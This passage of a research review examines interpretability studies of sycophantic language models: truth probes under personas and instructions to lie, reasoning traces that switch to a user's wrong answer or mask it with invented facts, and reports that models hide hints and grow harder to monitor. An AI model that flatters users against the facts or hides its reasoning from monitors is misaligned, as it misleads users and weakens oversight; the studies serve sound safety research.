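| Correct option as opposed to the promoted one | the options' tokens | argument for a wrong answer | Sun and colleagues, mainly Llama-3-8B | yes, but the probe may detect the promotion |
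| Unstated intermediate fact | last prompt token, middle to late layers | three unanimous peers | Ni and Zou, four models | yes in three models, and in Llama mainly with its first answer hidden |

The results conflict much less once it is clear what information is being read from the model. Late in the network, the last token mostly encodes what the model is about to write, so the correct letter disappears from it when the answer changes. An error signal or an unstated fact could be present without displacing the upcoming answer. For example, the last token could encode both B as the upcoming answer and some trace that B is wrong.

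The choice of prompt can also affect whether a model appears to have lost a fact or kept it. With the first answer in view, the bridge in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.03 when the peers were scripted and 0.20 when copies of the model debated freely. The comparison is rough because only 29 agents gave in during the free debates on facts the model knew.

Reading from other tokens can also give a different result. In Gemma-2-2B, the main attention heads in Pandey's study attend mostly to punctuation and to words such as "Am" and "correct" near the end of the prompt, and they do so in much the same pattern whether the claim is right or wrong. The information about whether the claim is right must therefore already be at those tokens before the heads copy it to the last token.

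These readouts show that a model can give in to the user while retaining part of what it needs for a correct answer, either a sign that the user is wrong or a step towards the answer. None of them shows the correct letter leading at the last token and then losing, which overruling in the strict sense would require. In the geography teacher's case, the model is therefore more likely to hold a trace that "Sydney" is wrong than a finished answer of "Canberra".

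## Does the truth direction itself change with the conversation?

If a model relabelled Sydney as the true answer, a truth probe would still separate the two cities clearly but would rank Sydney above Canberra. Several experiments have looked for this kind of reversal by changing the model's role or instructions, but not the user's identity. They show how context can affect a truth probe's reading, but they don't test the effect of a geography teacher's biography.

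### When the margin turns negative

To detect such a reversal, Lampinen and colleagues use their margin. A logistic regression gives the "Yes" and the "No" appended to each question a truth score φ, and the margin sums the differences:

margin = sum over questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

The margin can be negative even if some questions haven't reversed. Suppose that before a conversation, the correct answers to three questions score 4, 3 and 2 and the wrong ones −3, −2 and −1, so the margin is 7 + 5 + 3 = 15. Afterwards, the correct answers score −3, −2 and 0 and the wrong ones 1, 1 and −1, so the margin is −4 − 3 + 1 = −6, but the correct answer to the third question still scores higher than the wrong one.

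In the first test, researchers trained a probe on plain science questions in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model. They then applied it after a short scripted conversation in which a user declares a game of "opposite day" and the model answers two sample questions wrongly, for example by placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The declaration weakened the separation between true and false answers, and the sample answers reversed it. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed.

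In this game, the user has asked for the false answer, so the probe may have been tracking the requested answer all along, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. They retrained the probe on plain and opposite-day versions of the questions, using factually correct labels for both, to find a direction that distinguishes true from false in the same way with and without the game. Such a direction can only exist if Gemma's activity still separates true from false while Gemma gives false answers.

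### Reversals limited to one topic

The researchers then applied the retrained probe to two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other models had written both scripts, and the researchers replayed them as if Gemma had given the replies.

The margin for general science questions stayed positive, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. Gemma's own answers changed similarly, as this table of their accuracy shows.

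| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakra questions are the clearer test, since people dispute what a language model should answer when asked whether it has conscious experiences.

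The reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, the first layers where the probe could classify even general questions, and it persisted in later layers. The probe therefore never favored the correct chakra answer at one readable layer and the wrong answer at a later one, which is the pattern overruling would predict. But the probe read the answer token itself, and any overruling would have determined the answer before that token.

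Retraining the probe on opposite-day questions removes only one source of confusion. Nothing said earlier in that game bears on the particular fact in question, so the probe can succeed in training without distinguishing a true answer from one that fits the assistant's earlier claims. After a long conversation about chakras, those two answers differ.

Other variations suggest that the role matters more than the content. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Adding one exchange in which the model criticises its own chakra claims moved the margin partway back. Science fiction had much less effect. The margin barely changed after the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved only somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma.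 Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a part and that its underlying knowledge has not changed.

The effect was similar but weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. Smaller models may make less use of a long conversation. Qwen3-14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so there was no clear preference to reverse there.

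The researchers also steered Gemma at the token before its answer. Without a conversation, pushing along one direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "No". The effect on consciousness questions didn't reverse. Because this direction comes from a different token, the experiment doesn't test whether the reversed truth reading causes the false answers.

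### One sentence can move the next

A much shorter context can also change a probe's truth score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested pairs of related sentences in Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one example, the statement that four children are playing in some water is labeled correct, and then the statement that the children are wet is labeled correct or incorrect. The researchers applied the probe to the model's activity at the final "correct" or "incorrect". The first sentence affected the score for the second, as it should, but unrelated sentences often affected it too.

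They also moved the model's activity on the first sentence along the truth direction and measured the effect on the second. The results suggest that the model partly uses this direction to draw the inference. One would expect something like this from Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, in which a truth direction arises because true statements tend to appear together. A long conversation about chakras contains many such first sentences, compared with just one in the teacher's "I believe the capital is Sydney".

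Some reversals have nothing to do with roles or earlier claims. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the final full stop of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." It worked almost perfectly on these statements from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, and it ranked them correctly only in the middle layers. The researchers also found that asking the model to judge correctness changes the direction a probe learns. A comparison between two conversations is therefore fair only if both use the same layer and the same request.

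### Instructions to answer falsely

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, replaced the conversation with a single instruction. The system prompt told the model to assess a statement correctly, to assess it incorrectly, or simply to assess it, and the model replied "True" or "False". On simple statements, the instruction to answer incorrectly lowered accuracy from 97% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 98% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers write that all the models they tested readily followed this instruction, but in their results Mistral-7B still answered correctly 92% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 79%.

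The researchers trained probes in Llama and Gemma on the last token before the answer to predict the answer the prompt called for. The probes' accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma under all three prompts. They infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers change only the output.

The probes can't establish this because, as in Jayabahu's game, the deceptive prompt always requires the opposite of the true answer. A probe for one therefore also detects the other. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the results don't show whether a single direction keeps its meaning across prompts. A better test would apply the probe trained on the neutral prompt to the deceptive runs and check whether its ranking reverses.

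Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the average activity under each pair of prompts. In Llama, the honest and deceptive averages differed most around layers 10 to 16, while the honest and neutral averages stayed close (a cosine above 0.95). But each average includes both true and false statements. If true and false statements only traded places, as Canberra and Sydney did in the invented example, the average over a balanced set would stay the same. So the difference must reflect something more than a swap, such as the instruction to lie.

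### Historical characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that truth scores changed little when models played historical characters. They tested 15 personas, including Charles Darwin and a generic Athenian chronicler, on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B. They set up the personas with a system prompt, with question-and-answer pairs about the person's life, or by fine-tuning the model on 300 replies in character.

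Each persona has a set of false claims that the person would have believed and a set of false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Each claim appears in the user's turn, and a truth probe is applied at the claim's last token.

To compare models, the scores are rescaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After the light fine-tuning, the scores of claims the persona believed rose by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. Llama's rise was small even though the fine-tuned model answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time. But it defended the persona's false beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged. More intensive character training raised this to 62%, and the truth scores then rose by 0.12.

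The largest change came from emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice. This training, too, mostly affected particular topics. In Llama, truth scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, the two categories that moved most. The average rise was 0.11 across all 13 categories in the test and 0.01 for ordinary facts.

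In the misaligned Llama, statements moved along the truth direction, and the direction itself also changed. A probe retrained on this model had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original probe, compared with about 0.97 after light persona training, though the two figures come from different layers. The change in direction doesn't explain the rise of 0.28, which was measured with retrained probes, because the original probe gives an equal or larger rise.

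Taking on a persona tended to lower the truth scores of all kinds of statements, but scores fell less for falsehoods the persona believed than for falsehoods it would have rejected. At layer 56 of Llama, the difference was 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning, in the probe's original units, and it was positive for all 15 personas. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered scores by 0.91 for believed falsehoods, 1.88 for rejected ones and 2.38 for simple timeless truths. The layer 56 figures deserve more weight, because at layer 30 the probe couldn't separate ordinary true and false statements in chat format.

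Not all of this effect comes from the persona. In Llama at layer 30, the difference was 0.88 with question-and-answer pairs about the right person's life, 0.67 with pairs about other people, and 0.33 with pairs about unrelated subjects such as Antarctica. In Qwen, only pairs about the right person produced a positive difference.

### Separating truth from obedience

How researchers train a probe can determine whether the truth direction appears to reverse. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested three chat models with 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each model answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt couldn't reveal which was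 false. They applied the probes to the token that ends the reply, at layer 20 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

One probe was trained on plain true and false statements. The other was also trained on examples in which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, such as "No" when the correct answer is "Yes". The labels always matched the facts. The table gives the AUROC of both probes on the persona answers and on an obedience test.

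| Model | Persona answers, plain training | Persona answers, added examples | Obedience test, plain training | Obedience test, added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.668 | 0.900 | 0.035 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.215 | 0.988 | 0.044 | 1.000 |

In one example from the obedience test, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and the reply to "What is 7+6?" is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The plain probe nearly always ranked the wrong answer that followed the rule as truer.

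The second probe separated Gemma 4's answers almost perfectly in the right order, although the plain probe's results alone would look like a clear case of relabelling. A reversed score can therefore come from a probe that mixes truth with following instructions, while another direction still tracks the facts. Jayabahu's probes for allies and rivals showed the same pattern.

The second probe's performance may partly reflect style. The correct answers use the measured tone of an assistant, for example by citing expert consensus, while the false ones use the persona's voice. Rewriting both in the same tone would show how much style contributes. The probe also did worse on fictional worlds, scoring 0.693 in Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

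### Political roles

*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing political identity, although the identity belongs to the model rather than the user. A system prompt tells Llama-3.1-8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The researchers trained three kinds of truth probe without a persona and read them at the last token of the prompt.

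On uncontroversial facts, the probes were 94% to 99% accurate without a persona. They mostly stayed that accurate when a persona was added, though one probe fell from 97% to 88% in the conservative role. Their outputs changed much more on disputed claims. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the main probe's median probability of truth was 86% without a persona, 98% in the liberal role, and below 50% in the conservative role. This resembles the split between general and topic-specific facts in Gemma 3, but here the change came from one sentence instead of a long conversation.

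The shift was limited, since many claims that conservatives tend to endorse still read as untrue when the model played a conservative. The model also rarely took some of those positions in that role, such as denying climate change. The readings therefore seem to match what the model would say in the role, which is unsurprising at the last token of the prompt, where a probe can pick up the answer the model is about to give.

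### Why the results differ

The table sets out the differences that could explain the conflict.

| Study | Role or instruction | Where the reading comes from | Probe's training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | long conversation | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | plain and opposite-day questions | topic facts reverse, general facts hold |
| Long and colleagues | order to answer wrongly | last token before the answer | separate for each prompt | answer called for is readable, reversal untested |
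| Sturgeon and colleagues | historical persona | end of a claim in the user's turn | plain statements | small, selective shifts |
| von Klinski and colleagues | one-sentence persona | end of the model's reply | plain statements and orders to answer wrongly | facts stay readable |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | one-sentence political role | last token of the prompt | plain statements | disputed claims shift, ordinary facts hold |

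Token position probably explains part of the difference between the historical and political personas. Sturgeon and colleagues measure at the end of the claim, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues measure just before the model responds in character. The type of claim may also matter, since a model can more easily change its verdict on a political dispute than on whether an aether exists.

Whether the statement appears in the user's turn or the model's seems to matter less. Von Klinski and colleagues object that the model might not itself make a claim that appears in the user's turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues also scored their claims in the model's turn and report no significant change in the results.

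The two results that are hardest to reconcile both come from Gemma 3 27B. Lampinen and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues both trained probes on examples where the requested answer was false. One probe reversed after the chakra conversation. The other still scored 0.843 when the model played a "quantum manifestation life coach", a persona with somewhat similar beliefs. The model had apparently been making false claims for several turns in the chakra conversation, while the life coach had only a one-sentence prompt and a single reply.

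Prior commitment to a role is therefore a plausible explanation. The contrast between conversations and stories supports it, because the model and probe are the same in both. But the two probes also read different tokens, one after a bare "Yes" or "No" and the other after a whole sentence. Applying the second probe to the chakra conversation would show whether a direction that tracks the facts persists there too.

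### From the model's role to the user's identity

A user who mentions being a geography teacher isn't asking the model to play a role, and if this is their first message, the model has no earlier claims to stay consistent with. This is closer to a short persona prompt than to the chakra conversation, so a suitable probe would probably still separate true statements from false ones. The probe's readings seem more likely to reverse after several turns in which the model has already agreed that Sydney is the capital. Political labels may be different, since Fu and colleagues found that a user's group alone can slant a model's commentary. It is not yet known whether the user's group also shifts truth readings, as the model's own political role does.

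Ying and colleagues' test with expert users doesn't rule out relabelling, because the model gives the answer the expert named in both the honest and the sycophantic cases. If a truth probe scored an answer as true just because the expert named it, the probe couldn't tell the two cases apart. The near-chance score is about equally consistent with relabelling and with the probe not working on option letters.

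Researchers could settle this by measuring the margin between "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", varying separately whether the prompt includes the teacher's biography and whether it includes the stated opinion. They could do the same for a question about whether Australia's parliament sits in Canberra. If the margin reversed only for the first question, the change would be limited to the answer the teacher named. A reversal on both would mean the change also affected related questions, as it did with chakras.

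## What happens when the model reasons before answering?

In the experiments on layers, the model had to answer at once, so any switch from Canberra to Sydney had to happen inside the network. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought. Each word they write becomes input for the next, so the switch can happen between sentences instead of between layers. For example, a model can mention Canberra and then switch to the user's answer, Sydney, three sentences later.

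When a model reasons before answering, the correct answer may appear in the written reasoning, in the internal activity, in both or in neither. If the model writes that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra but still answers Sydney, a reader can see the correct answer without a probe. If it writes only about Sydney, a probe might still detect Canberra in the internal activity. When the text and the internal activity both contain the answer, they aren't independent evidence, because the probe may only be detecting the written word. The same problem arises with the first answers that Ni and Zou left in the conversation.

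### A sentence that changes the answer

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences where a model's reasoning turns towards agreeing with the user. They tested Falcon-H1R-7B and three Llama and Qwen models trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, the user talks about their worries or personal circumstances, then asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time when asked the question alone.

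To test a sentence in the model's reasoning, researchers cut the reasoning off just before that sentence and let the model finish from there 20 times. They then cut it off just after the sentence and did the same.

importance = accuracy from before the sentence − accuracy from after it

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 5 of 20 are correct after it, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The researchers call a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

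They also tracked the correct answer's lead over the user's answer at the end of each sentence. To do this, they added "the answer is:" and compared the options' probabilities. Like Yao and colleagues, they measured the lead as a log ratio, here log [P(correct) / P(user's answer)].

In one conversation, the user said that the 2011 earthquake and tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village in Japan. They then asked which geological events are most common along tectonic plate boundaries, and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. The table shows the ratio during part of the model's reasoning.

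| Sentence | What the model wrote | Log ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | hurricanes and tornadoes have more to do with weather | 4.5 |
| 4 | sedimentation may not be directly linked to plate boundaries | 5.4 |
| 5 | given what happened to the village, it leans towards the user's answer | −2.4 |
| 6 | earthquakes and volcanoes are related, but the question asks what is most common | 0.0 |
| 7 | underwater earthquakes can cause tsunamis | −0.6 |

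If the logarithm is natural, the correct answer went from about 220 times as probable as the user's to about one eleventh as probable at sentence 5, the anchor. One sentence later the two answers were equally probable, so the anchor didn't determine the final answer by itself, although the model ended up agreeing with the user.

In this trace, the model first favors the correct answer and then favors a different one, which the layer-by-layer readings of sycophantic answers had not shown. But the ratio measures what the model would output if it stopped reasoning at that point, not its internal activity. The researchers also picked this trace as an illustration.

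Duszenko and colleagues then tried to predict the ratio from the residual stream at the last token of each sentence, in the last quarter of the layers (layer 28 of 32 in the Llama model). Small neural networks explained 74% of its variation in Llama and 48% to 58% in the other models, while linear probes explained 14% to 46%. The model computes the ratio from this activity, so some success is unsurprising. The result is still useful because researchers could track the balance between two answers without interrupting the model. It doesn't show that the model still represents the correct answer once its output favors another.

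The researchers also conclude that the prompt doesn't determine whether the model gives in. Their probes were 73% to 78% accurate at the anchor but only 55% to 68% at the last token of the prompt. But guessing would be 50% accurate, and in every model except Llama, more than half of the probe's final advantage over guessing was already present before the model wrote anything.

The anchor labels also call for some caution. Accuracy can't fall by 0.5 more than twice in one trace unless it recovers in between. But the study reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in the Llama model's reasoning, and only about 140 of its 509 conversations contain a strong anchor, so those conversations would average about ten each. Either accuracy falls and recovers many times within a trace, or the labels were applied more loosely than the definition allows.

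### Comparing the activity with the text

Duszenko and colleagues tested whether the model's activity carries information beyond the text by comparing their probes with a classifier that uses only word counts. Both had to detect anchor sentences, here with a lower importance threshold of 0.2.

| Model | Probe | Word counts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
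| Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

These differences measure how well influential sentences can be detected, not how well the correct answer can be recovered. The 15.2-point difference in Llama also doesn't mean that a careful reader would miss what the probe detects, because word counts discard word order, while the vector at the end of a sentence can reflect everything before it, including the user's messages.

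Falcon combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in their own running state. The researchers suggest that the sycophancy signal sits in that state, where their probes can't reach it. They may be right, but the evidence they give is unreliable. They write that probes at layer 34 perform exactly at chance, yet their main results report 79.3% accuracy at that same layer for separating sycophantic anchors from sentences that commit the model to the correct answer.

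Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that probes and word-count classifiers beat language-model readers on six of nine tasks involving written reasoning. Both methods learn from labelled examples of the task, so part of a probe's advantage over a reader may come from this training rather than from access to the model's internal activity.

### Does reasoning protect the correct answer?

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models with and without written reasoning. The prompt included either the user's opinion ("I think the answer is ...") or a suggestion from a Stanford professor who wasn't the user. It included no biography. For factual and mathematical questions that the models answered correctly without a cue, the table gives the percentage on which they switched to the suggested wrong answer.

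| Model | User, no reasoning | User, reasoning | Professor, no reasoning | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model except Claude, where it increased it. (o3-mini reasons privately before it replies, so for this model the comparison is between hidden and visible steps.)

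A model can give fewer sycophantic answers without giving more correct ones. When Llama reasoned, 31% to 37% of its answers were neither its original answer nor the suggested one, compared with 4% to 5% when it answered directly. Feng and colleagues regard these changes as independent reasoning. But the original answers came from runs without reasoning, so reasoning might have changed some of them even without a cue.

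### Readings by layer and by tenth

Feng and colleagues examined Llama, Qwen and Gemma with the tuned lens, the trained version of the logit lens. At the position just before the answer letter, they subtracted the logit of the suggested answer from that of the model's original answer. Without a cue, the difference stayed near zero until the middle layers and then rose, much as in the experiments with single-token answers. With a cue, the late layers already leaned towards the suggested answer before the model had written any reasoning. Just telling the model to think step by step weakened this lean.

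They then divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and repeated the reading after each part, grouping the cases by whether the model adopted the suggested answer with and without reasoning. When it adopted that answer both times, the reading leaned further towards it as the reasoning went on. When it did so only without reasoning, the reading moved back to the original answer. When it did so only with reasoning, the reading moved towards the suggested answer. When it did so neither time, the reading stayed stable.

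Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning rather than being fixed at the start. But the way they sorted the cases nearly guarantees where each curve begins and ends, so only the path in between is new information. For example, a case in which the model gives in only when it doesn't reason has to start near the suggested answer and finish near the original one. To test whether the outcome is predictable from the start, one would take the cases that began with a lean towards the suggested answer and check whether the model's early activity differed between those that recovered and those that didn't.

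The researchers in this experiment always had the models choose the most probable next token. The prompt therefore determined both the reasoning and the final answer, even though that answer was often not the one favoured at the start. Duszenko and colleagues sampled tokens at random, so their models could finish the same reasoning in different ways.

In some models, reasoning often restored the original answer. Qwen gave in to the professor's suggestion on 865 factual and mathematical questions when it answered directly, and reasoning restored its original answer on 638 of them. Reasoning made it give in on 11 of the 301 questions where it had not given in when answering directly.

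### Sycophancy behind a justification

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the texts in which reasoning restored the original answer. Most didn't mention the user's or professor's opinion, so a reader would have no sign that the model had been leaning towards another answer. Open disagreement was more common with the professor than with the user.

The most common flaw in sycophantic reasoning about factual and mathematical questions was an abrupt switch, where the text supported one answer, or none, and then concluded with the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas, it tended to list only the advantages of the option the user preferred. Sycophantic reasoning hardly differed in length, vocabulary or grammar from reasoning without a cue.

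Feng and colleagues call this masking. The term fits the calculation errors better than the abrupt switches, because a reader can notice the switches. Feng and colleagues didn't count the same errors in wrong answers given without a cue, so some of the faulty calculations may be ordinary mistakes that happened to lead to the suggested answer.

### When the private reasoning contains the correct answer

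Reasoning models often write out their reasoning separately from the reply the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 12 open-weight models that received misleading hints with exam questions. Some hints gave a professor's opinion, and others claimed to come from a leaked answer key or the grading system. These hints contain no information about the user, so they are not identity cues. Following an answer key may also reflect a tendency to give the expected answer rather than to please anyone.

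In 10,506 cases, models chose the wrong answer named in the hint. Young searched the private reasoning and the answer text in these cases for words such as "professor" or "leaked". Such words appeared only in the private reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The share of cases where they appeared only in the private reasoning was lowest for Qwen3.5-27B (19.6%) and DeepSeek-R1 (23.7%), and highest for Step-3.5-Flash (94.7%) and GPT-OSS-120B (93.0%).

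On average, models mentioned the professor's hint in both their reasoning and their answer 58.8% of the time, more often than any other hint. The rate varied widely between models. In 80 of the 82 cases where DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale followed this hint, it mentioned the professor in its reasoning but not in its answer.

These percentages measure whether a model mentions the hint, not whether it reaches the correct answer. The cases also include questions the model might have got wrong without a hint. Evidence on whether models reach the correct answer comes from Young's reading of just over 60 cases, which gives no reliable rate for any model. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash correctly explained the anatomy of the right main bronchus and concluded that A was correct, then noted that the answer key listed C and replied only "C". In another, DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning supported the correct answer,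 but its reply gave a medical argument for the hinted answer that was absent from that reasoning.

For the anatomy question, the private text shows, without any probe, that the model produced the correct answer and then deferred to the user. This is clearer evidence than any probe of a single-token answer has given, though the text may leave out or misrepresent other reasons for the model's choice.

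### Can the text be enough?

Written reasoning is often the best evidence available to someone who can't inspect a model's internal activity. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors worked far better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they could see only its actions and final outputs. It also found that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor.

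But the strongest models depend less on writing their steps down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to AISI figures in a Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

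Models can recall the capital of Australia without written steps, so reasoning that doesn't mention Canberra is weak evidence that the model failed to retrieve it. AISI's result extends this problem to much harder questions. A model could work out the correct answer internally, choose the user's answer instead, and write only a justification for the user's answer. The models whose internals Duszenko and Feng examined had at most 9 billion parameters, so their written reasoning may reveal more of this process than a frontier model's would.

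Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show that a model would hide its disagreement with a user unprompted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing the steps down to better text prediction in the base model, which suggests that this ability will keep improving as models do.

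Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The method worked in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. But a sycophantic model could still earn this reward without ever mentioning Canberra, because a one-sided argument for Sydney is highly informative about the answer "Sydney".

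## Does a readable correct answer mean the model knows it?

Suppose a probe finds Canberra in the activity of a model that has just told the geography teacher that Australia's capital is Sydney. Whether the model knows the capital depends on what "know" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways. It can mean that the model answers Canberra when asked plainly, that its internal activity contains Canberra in a form a probe can decode, or that this activity guides what the model does, such as where it sends the teacher to visit Australia's parliament.

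A probe can detect information that a model makes little or no use of when answering. In Qwen3-8B, a probe could separate true statements from false ones even when the model itself couldn't. Genadi and colleagues' sycophancy probe was nearly perfect, but the direction it found barely affected Gemma's answers. Conversely, Llama-3.1-8B could recover a correct letter that probes of its opinion heads hadn't strongly detected.

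### Asking again without the pressure

A model's answer to a neutral prompt is the easiest evidence of its knowledge to check. Ying and colleagues treat that answer as the model's "true belief", and Vennemeyer and colleagues count an answer as known only if the model gives it under such a prompt.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, ran such a check on two Qwen chat models. A user who gives no biography asks a question based on a false assumption, such as why swimming right after eating causes dangerous stomach cramps. If the model corrects the assumption, the user objects, up to four times. Separately, the researchers showed each model the false assumption and its correction and asked which was true.

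Qwen2.5-14B chose the correction in 95.6% of the cases where it had accepted the assumption straight away, and Qwen3.5-35B did so in 97.1%. Both chose it in 98.9% of the cases where they had corrected the assumption in their first reply.

Guessing between the two statements would give a score of 50%. If Qwen2.5-14B either knew the answer or guessed at random, its score of 95.6% means it knew about 91% of the facts (0.91 + 0.09/2 ≈ 0.956). Recognising a correction is also easier than producing one, and seeing the two statements side by side is a clue that one of them is a myth. Even so, ignorance can explain only a small part of the sycophancy in these models.

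Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, instead changed the conversation after a model had accepted a user's wrong answer. The model first had to answer a factual question correctly in two different wordings. The user then pushed one wrong answer in up to four messages, by contradicting the model, asserting the answer confidently, repeating it and appealing to an authority. As soon as the model adopted that answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued copies of it in different ways.

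Llama 3.2 3B adopted the wrong answer on 300 of the 313 questions it had passed. In a separate set of 46 such cases, the researchers kept the final question the same and varied what came before it.

| What came before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| the full conversation, with the pressure | 16 |
| the original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| the original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
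| nothing | 41 |

The difference between 16 and 42 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Its size is less certain, because an earlier run of the same full conversations produced 7 correct answers instead of 16. The corresponding differences in the Qwen and DeepSeek models did not remain significant, and some of these models returned to the correct answer without help. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B adopted the wrong answer on 62 questions, then gave the correct one on all 62 when the researchers asked again in the same conversation.

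A model that doesn't return to the correct answer may hedge or decline to answer rather than repeat the user's error. In an earlier set of 126 full conversations with five models, the final answer was correct in 68 and repeated the user's error in 20. The model hedged or declined to answer in another 36.

Dutta and colleagues warn that recovering an answer doesn't show what the model represented internally. Llama might have represented the correct answer throughout the conversation, or it might have retrieved it again after the pressure ended. The Qwen check has the same limit. It tests what a model can do away from the user, so it doesn't show what the model's internal activity contained while it was agreeing.

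Treating the plain answer as what the model really believes is also a problem, because a model can change its answer after learning something from the user without being insincere. Dutta and colleagues tried a safeguard that responded to any change of answer by asking the question again in two fresh conversations, and used the result if the two agreed. When the user had offered a genuine correction, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 out of 200 to zero.

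### What else a probe could be reading

Researchers can apply a probe to the pressured run itself, so they don't have to test the model at a different moment. But it's hard to know what the probe has detected.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using LLaMA-30B's activity at the last word. At the final layer, the probes classified 83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53%.

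Their broader objection applies even to probes that handle negation. Researchers can label a statement only if its truth is settled, and settled truths are usually also widely believed, found in textbooks and socially acceptable to say. A probe could be detecting any of these properties.

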